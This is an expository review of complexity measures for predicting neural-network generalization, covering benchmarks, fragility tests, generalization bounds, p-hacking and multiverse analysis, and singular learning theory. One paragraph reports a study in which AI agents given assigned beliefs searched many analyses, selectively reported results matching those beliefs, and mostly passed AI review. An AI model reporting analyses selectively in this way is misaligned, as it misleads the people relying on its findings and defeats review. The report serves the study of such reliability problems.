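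Whether to judge a complexity measure by its average or its worst-case error depends on what the measure is for. Suppose measure A orders every pair correctly in 95 environments and every pair wrongly in five, while measure B is wrong about 40% of the pairs in all 100. A has an average error of 5% and a worst-case error of 100%. For B, both are about 40%. Someone who wants to pick the best network from a similar mix of configurations should use A. But if the claim is that networks generalize because they are simple in A's sense, the five reversals are counterexamples, however low A's average error is. Dziugaite and colleagues want a theory of generalization, so they judge a measure by its worst case. A drawback is that adding environments can raise the worst-case error but never lower it, so the verdict depends on how widely researchers search.

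Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some based on layer norms occasionally rose when they should have fallen, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. Measures based on norms did best when only the learning rate changed. Width was a poor test because it hardly affected generalization. Of 4,000 environments in which only the width changed, just 328 showed a difference larger than the noise.

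Dziugaite and colleagues found that every measure had trouble predicting the effect of changing depth. One measure of flatness correctly predicted the effect of going from a depth of 3 to 4 but failed from 4 to 5, and almost all of its failures came from CIFAR-10. On that data set, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did very well. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did. In both studies, though, the path norm and flatness did fairly well on average and spectral measures did badly.

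### A competition with hidden networks

A fairer test would use networks that the designer of a measure has never examined. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe such a contest, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with larger generalization gaps. The contest had eight tasks, each with its own collection of image classifiers. Entrants could download two of the collections and see their scores on two more. The last four decided the winner, and each team could submit only one final program for them. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet some with the same architecture differed by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

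The organizers scored each entry by how much its ordering of two networks reveals about which has the larger gap:

score = minimum over O of I(V_C; V_g | O) / H(V_g | O)

V_C records which of two networks has the higher complexity score, V_g records which has the larger generalization gap, and O is a set of hyperparameters whose values are already known. I is the information that V_C gives about V_g, and H is the total uncertainty about V_g, so the ratio runs from 0 to 1. Taking the minimum over O prevents a measure from scoring well merely because it tracks, say, depth. In Jiang and colleagues' earlier experiments, the ratio for the spectral bound was only 0.08 when depth was known, compared with about 0.22 for most other single hyperparameters.

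This score doesn't depend on direction. A measure that ordered every pair backwards would get a perfect 1, because its ordering could be reversed to get the correct one. A high score is therefore evidence that a measure is informative about generalization, but not that low complexity goes with good generalization.

The contest did not identify one kind of simplicity that best predicts generalization. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the winning team based its predictions on the signals inside each network. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), an entrant's report, notes that the most predictive measure varied from task to task.

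Work after the contest showed that generalization can be predicted well without measuring complexity. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) made an artificial test set with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce images resembling its training data. On tasks that involved CIFAR-10 or one common type of architecture, a network's accuracy on these images predicted the gap much better than the contest's top three entries did. *Input margins can predict generalization too* points out that this method is useful in practice but does not connect generalization to any characteristic of the network.

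A network's margin on an example is the distance from that example to the nearest input that the network would classify differently. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) found that large margins go with good generalization in some settings but not in others. Mouton got better predictions by measuring the distance only along directions in which the data vary substantially, and this version outperformed other recent measures on the PGDL tasks. Ignoring how the network behaves far from realistic images helped here, as it did with effective degree.

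### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, test whether a measure stays stable when a change in training barely affects performance. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was closer to 0.1 and both rose and fell. When Adam's learning rate was cut to 0.001, the norm started above 10⁵ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed across the three setups.

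The path norm's response to harder data also reversed with the learning rate. Corrupting a larger share of the labels makes the target function more complex. Under SGD, the path norm fell as corruption increased at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because their order changes.

Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation based on linear regression, where the mathematics is simpler. Suppose that training finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_p norm (the pth root of the sum of |w|^p over all weights w), and that we measure the ℓ_r norm of that fit. For p between 1 and 2, the measured norm keeps moving in one direction as data are added if r < 2(p − 1), and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). With r = 1.5, for example, it keeps moving when p = 2 but levels off when p = 1.5. How the measured norm behaves therefore depends on which norm training minimizes. Changing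 the optimizer of a deep network may have a similar effect on the path norm, though they offer this only as an analogy.

One could defend the path norm by arguing that different optimizers find different functions and that a good measure should reflect this. Networks with equal test error can still compute different functions, since they may be wrong on different images. Answering this argument requires comparing two networks that compute exactly the same function.

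### The same function at every step

Zhang and Louis construct such pairs from networks with normalization layers, where multiplying all the weights by a constant c leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling a single hidden unit doesn't change the path norm, but multiplying all the weights by c does.

The construction relies on the fact that multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient of the loss by c. To have the same effect, a step must be c times as long, so the learning rate must be c² times as large.

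In SGD without momentum, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then subtracts η times the gradient. Suppose a second run uses no weight decay and instead multiplies its learning rate by 1/(1 − ηλ)² at each step. After t steps, its weights point in the same direction as those of the first run but are (1 − ηλ)^(−t) times as large. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they are about 148 times as large after 100,000 steps, yet the two networks have computed the same function throughout.

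Zhang and Louis's theorem covers SGD with momentum and a range of growth rates, each with a matching weight decay schedule. On MNIST, they found that faster growth raised the path norm and several other measures by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. The objection that the networks compute different functions doesn't apply here, because the theorem guarantees that the functions are identical.

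They also calculated how much each measure typically differs between two networks whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other. The typical ratio was about 3 for the path norm and about 10²⁸ for the product of the layers' spectral norms. These ratios are hard to compare across measures, because taking the square root of a measure's scores would shrink its ratio without changing how it ranks networks. A low ratio also doesn't make a measure good, since the number of weights has a ratio of exactly 1 but ranks networks poorly.

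### A bound based on the prior over functions

Some measures respond too little instead of too much. PAC-Bayes bounds limit a network's error by comparing its weights after training with a distribution chosen beforehand. One measure from this family combines the weight norm ‖w‖ with σ, the amount of random noise that the weights can tolerate:

C = √[ (‖w‖² / 4σ² + log(n/δ) + 10) / n ]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Researchers have regarded this measure as one of the most reliable. But when Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure gave nearly the same value for all three, although the test errors clearly differed.

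A bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020 does distinguish the three data sets. It uses P(S), the probability that random weights compute a function that fits the entire training set S. For a task with two classes, the error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are again small probabilities of failure. Take 10,000 examples and set both probabilities to 0.05. If P(S) is e^(−1000), the bound guarantees an error below about 10%. If P(S) is e^(−3000), the guarantee weakens to 26%. For labels with no pattern, for which random weights do no better than coin flips, P(S) is 2^(−10,000) and the bound is about 50%, the rate for guessing.

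Zhang and Louis found that the bound ranked the three data sets correctly and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. It also fell with the error as the training set grew. This supports the idea that the prior over functions explains much of why some data sets are easier to learn than others.

The bound takes the same value for all networks that share an architecture and a training set, however they were trained, so it cannot compare them. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, for example, it could not distinguish networks that differ only in learning rate, weight decay or optimizer. It also applies to a function drawn at random, weighted by the prior, from those that fit the data, and training may find a different function. To estimate P(S), researchers treat the network as if it were infinitely wide. This approximation leaves out feature learning, in which training reshapes the network's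 internal signals, even though feature learning can be crucial on some data sets. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound as a reference point for judging other measures.

### Why no measure can be accurate everywhere

Many generalization bounds are too loose to be informative when calculated for real networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls it a "double blow" that they also fail to rank networks correctly. One might hope that better proofs or a better measure would fix both problems. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that for a large class of bounds this hope is misplaced. The bounds have the form

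error on new data < error on training data + C(h, S)

where h is the function that the network learned and S is the training set. A bound is uniformly tight if its two sides are close for every learning algorithm and every distribution of data.

Suppose, for example, that a network trained on a set S of 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs learns a function h that fits all of S. Its error over all 128 inputs is zero if the true function is h, but 50% if the true function agrees with h only on the training inputs. C(h, S) is the same in both cases because h and S are the same, so any error estimate based only on C(h, S) must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

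The theorem is much more general than this hand-picked pair. A class of functions has VC dimension d if d is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate computed from h and S is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

If C can also depend on the learning algorithm, tight bounds are possible in some cases. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, its error on the training examples is an excellent estimate of its error on new ones, but it learns nothing. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns a rich enough set of functions well, no bound can be tight for it on every distribution. If an algorithm learns a suitable set of parity functions, any estimate of its error on new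 examples must sometimes be off by at least 1/4.

They argue that the first result covers bounds based on the path norm, spectral norms and flatness when applied to large networks, but acknowledge that others may classify these bounds differently. The theorem does not rule out bounds that are tight for particular algorithms on particular kinds of data, and they recommend studying such bounds.

Correct ranking is a weaker requirement than tightness, but the seven-bit example shows that ranking has limits too. Suppose two networks fit the same training data with different functions, h₁ and h₂. If the measure gives h₁ the lower score, the ranking is right when h₁ is the true function and wrong when h₂ is. The two functions and the training data don't determine which is true. A measure based on these can rank networks correctly only if the true functions that occur in practice tend to score low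 on it. A high correlation with generalization is therefore evidence about the data as well as the networks.

### Predicting generalization and being selected by training

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that training can reduce a measure that barely predicts generalization. Weight decay penalizes the weight norm, and two of the three weight decay values they tried were above zero, yet the norm's overall correlation with the generalization gap was only 0.073. Their results also suggest that a measure can predict generalization even if training does not minimize it. The variance of the gradients at the end of training had a correlation of 0.311, although no term in the loss penalizes it.

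Such mismatches can arise when a hyperparameter affects the measure and the generalization gap separately. If a higher learning rate lowers both, the two will correlate even if the measure has no influence on generalization. Jiang and colleagues explain why adding the measure to the loss as a penalty often doesn't show whether it has such an influence. The penalty may make training harder for unrelated reasons, or it may bring no improvement because the optimizer was already keeping the measure low.

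Even when an algorithm minimizes a measure, that measure may not be the reason it generalizes. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that chooses the smallest weights able to separate two classes by a fixed margin. The norm of those weights can give an informative bound on the classifier's error. But doubling all the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any predicted label, so the norm is informative about the error only because of how the algorithm chose the weights.

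These correlations also come from comparing trained networks with one another, whereas simplicity bias is a claim about how trained networks differ from the other functions that fit the training data. In the seven-bit example, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples. Suppose that a thousand training runs all end at functions far simpler than nearly all of these. The small differences in complexity among the thousand might be unrelated to which generalizes best, so τ could be close to zero even though training very strongly favors simple functions.

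## What goes wrong when the measure is chosen after seeing the results?

If researchers calculate many complexity measures for a set of trained networks and report only the one that best predicts the generalization gap, the reported correlation will tend to be too high. A measure can rank first partly by luck, which won't carry over to other networks. Researchers also make other choices, and examples in earlier sections show how much each can matter.

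| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Measure | AND is simpler than a copied bit by average sensitivity but more complex by degree |
| Perturbation radius | Sharpness paired with the weight norm misorders 49.5% of ResNet pairs under tiny perturbations and 3.4% under large ones |
| Normalization | Multiplying a classifier's scores by 10 can push adaptive sharpness towards zero, unless one normalizes the scores first |
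| Input order | Parity's LZ complexity is 91 in numerical order and 21 in running-parity order |
| Inputs tested | Majority's average sensitivity is 2.19 over all inputs and 0 over the two-string data set |
| Networks included | The path norm beats the Fisher-Rao measure when only depth varies and loses to it when only weight decay varies |
| Statistic | A measure that tracks only depth has a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11 |

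Five measures with three settings each, two sets of inputs, two collections of networks and two statistics already allow 120 different analyses.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could choose between outcome variables, add participants, control for gender and drop one of three conditions. When the researcher could do all four, 61% of the simulated experiments gave a statistically significant result, compared with the nominal 5%. They also ran a real experiment in which people who had listened to a Beatles song appeared to be almost a year and a half younger than people who had heard another song. The difference was significant only when they controlled for the age of each participant's father, one of many variables they had collected.

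This can happen without any intent to deceive. Simmons and colleagues argue that when the right choice is unclear, researchers who want a particular result tend to convince themselves that whichever choice produces it is the right one.

### Forty measures and no real relation

Imagine that 40 complexity measures are independent of one another and have nothing to do with generalization. Each has a 5% chance of passing a standard significance test, so the chance that at least one passes is

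1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

With 27 networks, a correlation passes this test if it is above about 0.38 or below −0.38. The largest of the 40 correlations, ignoring sign, would typically be about 0.45. Some of the correlations that pass by luck will have the wrong sign for simplicity bias, but there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes with the right sign.

Real measures are correlated, which lowers these figures. If all 40 were the same measure under different names, the chance of a false positive would be 5%. Assuming normally distributed scores, the chance would be about 57% if every pair of measures had a correlation of 0.5, and about 18% if the correlation were 0.9.

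The networks may also overlap, which makes false positives more likely. Suppose the 27 networks differ in several settings, but the generalization gap depends almost entirely on the learning rate, which takes three values. The networks then form three groups. A measure that also depends mainly on the learning rate can put these groups in six orders, one of which matches the gap. If 40 such measures ordered the groups at random, about seven would match exactly, and each of those would have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the gap. In effect there are three data points instead of 27, and the usual significance test doesn't account for this.

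When researchers compare individual functions, a free choice of measure can make the claim of simplicity bias impossible to refute. For example, a researcher can cite average sensitivity if a network learns AND instead of copying a bit, or degree if it copies the bit.

### Three published meanings of "simple"

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the notion of simplicity in earlier work "remains vague", and they gave a precise definition. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible using that feature. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate across five separate bands of values.

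When both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, trained networks relied only on the one-piece feature. In another data set, noise limited the one-piece feature to 95% accuracy, while each of the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy feature, so simplicity bias made generalization worse, even on new data from the same source.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, used a definition that applies to a whole network. A projection P keeps the part of an input that lies along a few chosen directions, and P⊥ keeps the rest. A network f shows the bias if its output depends almost entirely on the first part:

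f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁) for any two data points x₁ and x₂

A separate model trained only on the P⊥ part must also reach high accuracy. This ensures the network is ignoring useful information, not just noise. It also means that whether a network shows the bias depends on what else the data contain. Morwani and colleagues proved that certain very wide networks with one hidden layer have this bias, and found it in experiments on real photographs.

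In work on random networks, "simple" has often meant low LZ complexity, as in the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues.

These three definitions can rank even short Boolean functions differently, such as majority on seven bits and the equality test, which outputs 1 when the last two bits match. A single linear boundary separates the two outputs of majority, but equality needs two pieces, so majority is simpler by the number of pieces. Equality is simpler by LZ score, with 28 to majority's 70. The two functions tie on the number of directions, because a network can compute either from a single sum of inputs.

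Each of these definitions is legitimate. Shah and colleagues built theirs into their synthetic data before training, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the results. The problem arises when someone cites all three lines of work as support for the single claim that "networks prefer simple functions". Evidence that networks rely on features with few linear pieces is not evidence that they favor low LZ complexity, and the two preferences could have opposite effects on generalization.

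### Reporting the best variant

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang and colleagues openly report the best correlation over several variants of each measure. They tried three perturbation radii for ordinary sharpness and five for adaptive sharpness. For their own measure, effective degree, they tried raw and normalized versions, and on ImageNet they also tried compressing the network's outputs to one, three or ten dimensions. They say they also tested other ways of weighting the polynomial's terms, including by squared coefficients, and kept the one that worked best.

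On CIFAR-10, the search tried at least as many variants of sharpness as of effective degree, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the additional choice of weighting helped only effective degree. If the 27 ResNet settings were 27 independent data points, lucky selection among a few variants could not produce a correlation as high as the reported 0.94.

A larger concern is that learning rate could explain much of the variation in both effective degree and the gap. It varied by a factor of 100, while batch size varied by a factor of four and weight decay never exceeded 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues also found positive correlations for a vision transformer and for CLIP models, which partly addresses this concern.

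They also tested how much some of their choices matter when effective degree is used as a penalty during training. Replacing Chebyshev polynomials with another standard family changed accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The spacing of the sample points along each line made little difference for polynomials of degree 3, but at degree 14, spacing the points evenly cut accuracy from about 90% to 78%.

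### Rerunning a claim across many choices

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, proposed making this kind of check systematic with a multiverse analysis, which lists the reasonable options for each decision and reruns the study across their combinations. There are usually too many combinations to run, so they fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next runs that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They aim to map where a claim holds rather than to find the single best setting, as ordinary tuning does.

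They first examined a claim that SGD with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) generalizes better than Adam. They compared the two on CIFAR-10 at 96 combinations of the learning rate and a minor setting of Adam. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the performance gap between them, so researchers who each used a different fixed learning rate could have reached opposite conclusions.

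Their other case, which is closer to complexity measures, concerns large-batch training. Many researchers had reported that it makes networks generalize worse, and some had blamed sharper minima. Bell and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, architecture and data set over 224 runs, and analyzed the 100 that fitted at least 99% of their training data. Test accuracy held up with larger batches as long as the learning rate rose too. After accounting for the learning rate, they found no consistent evidence that large batches hurt generalization. If that is right, researchers had used sharpness to explain an effect that depended on how they set the learning rate. The pattern held on two data sets, but on a third, no network that fitted the training data exceeded 1% test accuracy.

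One objection is that researchers must still choose which options count as reasonable. Bell and colleagues reply that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a single point, and that critics can extend a range that is stated explicitly. Their own analysis still required decisions, such as the 99% cutoff, which excluded more than half the runs. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the whole project took 1,138 hours of GPU time, or roughly $775.

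*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports a multiverse analysis that reanalyzed the data from one published study using 3,072 combinations of nine decisions. Only six combinations reproduced the original findings.

The "fragility audit" of Zhang and Louis applies a similar idea to complexity measures, changing one training setting at a time. Among other things, it checks whether a measure stabilizes once the network has fitted all its training data. The path norm fails this check. In one run with Adam it rose about a hundredfold and was still rising after the network had fitted the data, while under SGD it slowly fell. Researchers therefore also have to choose when to calculate the measure. Because the audit changes one setting at a time, it could miss joint effects like the one Bell and colleagues found between learning rate and batch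 size.

### Why researchers need some freedom

Nobody knew in advance which measures would be informative, so requiring researchers to commit to one from the start would have slowed the search. Jiang and colleagues had to test many measures to tell the useful ones from the useless ones. Simmons and colleagues also defend exploration, as long as researchers label it as exploration or follow it with an exact replication of the design and analysis that worked.

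Another defense is to check whether a result holds for several measures, which makes it more convincing. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their test with measures other than LZ complexity for this reason. How much this adds depends on how correlated the measures are. In the example with 40 useless measures, an average of two pass the test by chance whether or not the measures are correlated, but correlated measures tend to pass together. When at least one passes, the average number that pass is about 2.3 if the measures are independent and about 11 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. In the second case, a researcher could report that 11 measures support the finding when all 11 reflect the same accident. Since many measures are correlated across random networks, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent measures.

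### Naming the measure in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording the planned analysis before collecting data. For a complexity measure, the plan would have to specify the measure and its settings, such as the radius for sharpness or the input order for LZ complexity, along with the networks, the inputs and the statistic. Looking back at their earlier paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) strongly recommend preregistration. They point out that it still allows exploratory analyses but lets readers distinguish them from planned ones.

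Preregistration has two weaknesses here. Researchers can often train a small set of networks in a few hours, so they could look at the results before registering the plan, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) also points out that a preregistered result still reflects only one combination of the possible choices. It can't show whether another reasonable measure would have given a different answer. Bell and colleagues therefore suggest preregistering a whole multiverse analysis.

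### Reporting every measure tried

Reporting every measure tested takes little work and lets readers correct for the number of tests. One standard correction divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. With 40 measures and 27 independent networks, this raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.38 to about 0.59. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections as a general solution because it is often unclear how many choices contributed to a result. The correction works better for a fixed list of measures than for informal decisions about which networks to exclude.

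Without full reporting, reviewers may be unable to detect the search. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs about the answer. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Their conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs, yet 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review for major errors. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes, so searching through many analyses is now easy.

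Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A low m-value is a warning sign. If only one of 40 equally weighted, reasonable measures gives a correlation as high as the reported one, the m-value is 1/40. The m-value depends on which measures count as reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that there is no "correct" multiverse, or set of alternative analyses, and that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. For example, including many weight norms that rescaling can change arbitrarily could make a good function-space measure look like a fluke.

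### Testing on new architectures

A measure that succeeded by luck on one collection of networks has no advantage on a new one, so testing on new networks removes most of the benefit of searching for a measure. The PGDL competition did this by hiding the networks that decided the winner. The new test should vary different settings as well as use different architectures, because if it varies the learning rate in the same way as the old one, a measure that merely tracks the learning rate will succeed again.

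Researchers should also state beforehand where they expect the measure to work. Even Dziugaite and colleagues, who judge measures by their worst case, accept that any useful theory of generalization has a limited scope. But if researchers can change the scope after each failure, no failure will count against the measure.

### Choosing functions on which the measures disagree

The most direct way to test which kind of simplicity networks prefer is to use functions that two measures rank in opposite orders. Majority and the equality test are a convenient pair. They agree on exactly 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, and both output 1 on half of those 64. We can train a network on these 64 inputs, which both functions fit perfectly, and then test it on the other 64, where the functions differ.

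If the network mostly follows majority, the result supports counting linear pieces. If it mostly follows equality, the result supports LZ complexity, and also degree and formula length, which rank equality as simpler too. An even split would be hard to interpret, because a learner with no preference would match each function on about half the test inputs, and so might a network that learned some third function.

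One pair is not enough to decide between the measures, because the two functions also differ in other ways. Equality depends on two bits and majority on all seven, and a network might favor one for that reason alone. Using many pairs would help separate these explanations, but researchers could then report only the pairs that support their preferred measure. They can avoid this by fixing a selection rule before training, such as drawing pairs at random from all those that the two measures rank in opposite order by at least a set margin.

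## Is there one measure that captures what training selects?

Testing networks on pairs of functions that two measures rank differently can rule out a measure, but it doesn't explain why training would follow any measure. Three candidates come with an explanation: a function's probability under random weights, the learning coefficient, and description length. Some researchers think no single measure can work for every architecture and task.

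### Prior probability

Suppose we draw weights at random over and over, and keep only the networks that fit the training set S. For every function f that fits S, the probability of ending up with f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the prior over functions and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The proposal is that SGD ends at each function about as often as this random sampling does. The matching complexity measure is −log₂ P(f). It avoids the circularity of defining simplicity by what training selects, because we can estimate P(f) without training anything.

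Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and stopped each run as soon as the network got every training image right. They identified the function it had learned by its labels on 100 other images, which allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) labelings. They then compared a million training runs with a million samples from a method that approximates random sampling by treating the network as infinitely wide.

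The same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 labelings that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The neural tangent kernel's approximation of gradient descent produced labelings that covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs, so it predicted SGD less well than random sampling did.

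The match was much worse when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. The shared labelings still covered 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, and trained networks had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for random ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that if one function occupies vastly more of the weight space than another, almost any optimizer will reach it more often. They suggest that random labels make these differences in weight space smaller, so the details of the optimizer matter more.

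*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) sampled weights directly, without the infinite-width approximation. Its "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats until a network classifies all the training images correctly. The experiments used a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights and 2 to 32 training images from two classes. This network can fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, yet the guessed networks were about as accurate on the test images as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalize well take up more of the weight space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that this hypothesis predicts much the same as the proposal about the prior.

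Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, and SGD did much better without that restriction. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found another problem, with the starting weights. When weights started between −1 and 1 and the networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With weights that large, the loss is close to zero once the network labels the training images correctly, so SGD barely changes the weights after that. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

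This is strong evidence that prior probability doesn't fully explain what training selects. Doubling all the weights in one layer of this network changes none of its labels, so the scale of the weights has no effect on guess and check. SGD therefore found better functions while the prior over labelings stayed the same.

One reply is that the prior still explains most of SGD's gain over chance. A learner with no bias would score 50%. SGD scores 46 percentage points above that, and random sampling accounts for about 33 of those points. SGD's advantage over random sampling may also shrink with more data. Guess and check can't test this, because a random labeling fits 32 two-class examples only once in about four billion tries.

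Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this limit for networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time, with a growing penalty on combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They used the size of each combination's penalty to work out how many weight settings produce it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 and 600 training images, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. That fits both the large gap Peleg and Hein found with a few images and the close match Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000.

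The effect of network size is less settled. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helped SGD but hardly affected random sampling, while adding layers hurt both. But in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that random sampling generalizes better with depth in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network.

### From probable functions to short programs

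Pakman and colleagues argue that volume can't be the basic explanation of generalization, because whether a function generalizes depends on data outside the training set. We also need to explain why the functions that take up most of the volume in weight space tend to suit real data. The usual explanation is that these functions have short descriptions.

The argument comes from coding theory. Suppose that each weight can take only finitely many values, as on a real computer. A program can then go through all the weight settings, work out P(f) for every function, and assign short codewords to probable functions and long ones to improbable functions. A standard code gives f a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. To describe f, we need only the codeword and the program that decodes it, so

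K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c

where c is the length of a program that specifies the network, the distribution of its weights and the decoding procedure. A function with probability 1/1,000 therefore has a description of about 10 bits plus c. This is the reasoning behind the upper bound on P(f) that researchers fit to random networks.

But a short program doesn't make a function probable. The equality test on five bits was one example. Another is the identity function on binary numbers, which returns its input unchanged and has one of the shortest programs possible. A fully connected network has to learn each output bit separately, because different outputs use different weights, so what it learns about copying one bit doesn't carry over to the others. If we train it only on odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, and the network can fit that output by always answering 1. It will then tend to get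 even numbers wrong.

In a simple case, we can calculate that the prior favors the identity function no more than functions with longer descriptions. Take seven perceptrons that each read all seven input bits, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each perceptron copies a given bit with probability 1 in 645,120, so the probability that every perceptron copies its own bit is about 2⁻¹³⁵. There are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways to choose which bit each perceptron copies, and all are equally likely, even though specifying an arbitrary one takes about 20 bits and "copy your own bit" takes almost none.

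Someone who favors prior probability can accept all this, because the network's prior would lead us to expect it to generalize badly on the identity function. But then −log₂ P(f) isn't program length, and a scrambled wiring counts as exactly as simple as the identity.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory replaces the probability of a function with the way volume shrinks around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the best. For small ε, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

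V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

and λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is w², a loss below ε requires |w| < √ε, so λ is 1/2. Each further weight that matters in this way adds another 1/2, and a weight that doesn't matter adds nothing. In the network a · ReLU(bx) with the loss ½(ab − 1)², only the product ab matters, so λ is 1/2 despite the two weights, and rescaling them doesn't change it.

The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which starts with a distribution over weights and updates it on n examples. The probability that it gives to a region of weights is roughly e^(−F), up to a factor shared by all regions, where

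F ≈ nL + λ log n

and L is the lowest average loss in the region. F is called the free energy. The second term arises because n examples can't reliably separate weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so the region counts in proportion to V(1/n), or cn^(−λ).

Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, while a refined one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 145 and 445, so the crude solution is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,058 and 10,576, so the refined solution is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 49,000 examples.

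This formula balances fit against complexity without requiring a choice of programming language. Its main weakness is that it is accurate only for large n. It leaves out the constant c, which can matter until n is very large. If one region has V(ε) = 10⁻⁶ε² and another has V(ε) = ε³, the second has the higher learning coefficient but counts for more until n reaches a million. λ also depends on the data distribution, so it is not a fixed property of a function.

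SGD isn't Bayesian learning either. Mingard and colleagues found a close match between the two, but it broke down when they randomized some labels. The match also concerns which labelings are probable, not whether their probabilities follow λ.

#### Short programs with different learning coefficients

λ and program length can rank programs differently. Suppose each symbol in a program has a small probability ε of being misread each time the computer reads it. These probabilities act as the weights, and the program is exactly right when they are all zero.

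If a single misreading of a symbol can spoil the output, the probability of a wrong answer grows in proportion to ε. Under squared error the loss grows as ε², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. Suppose instead that the program runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. A wrong answer then needs two misreadings, which happens with probability about 3ε², so the loss grows as ε⁴ and the symbol adds only 1/4 to λ. In general, a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program can tolerate s misreadings of it.

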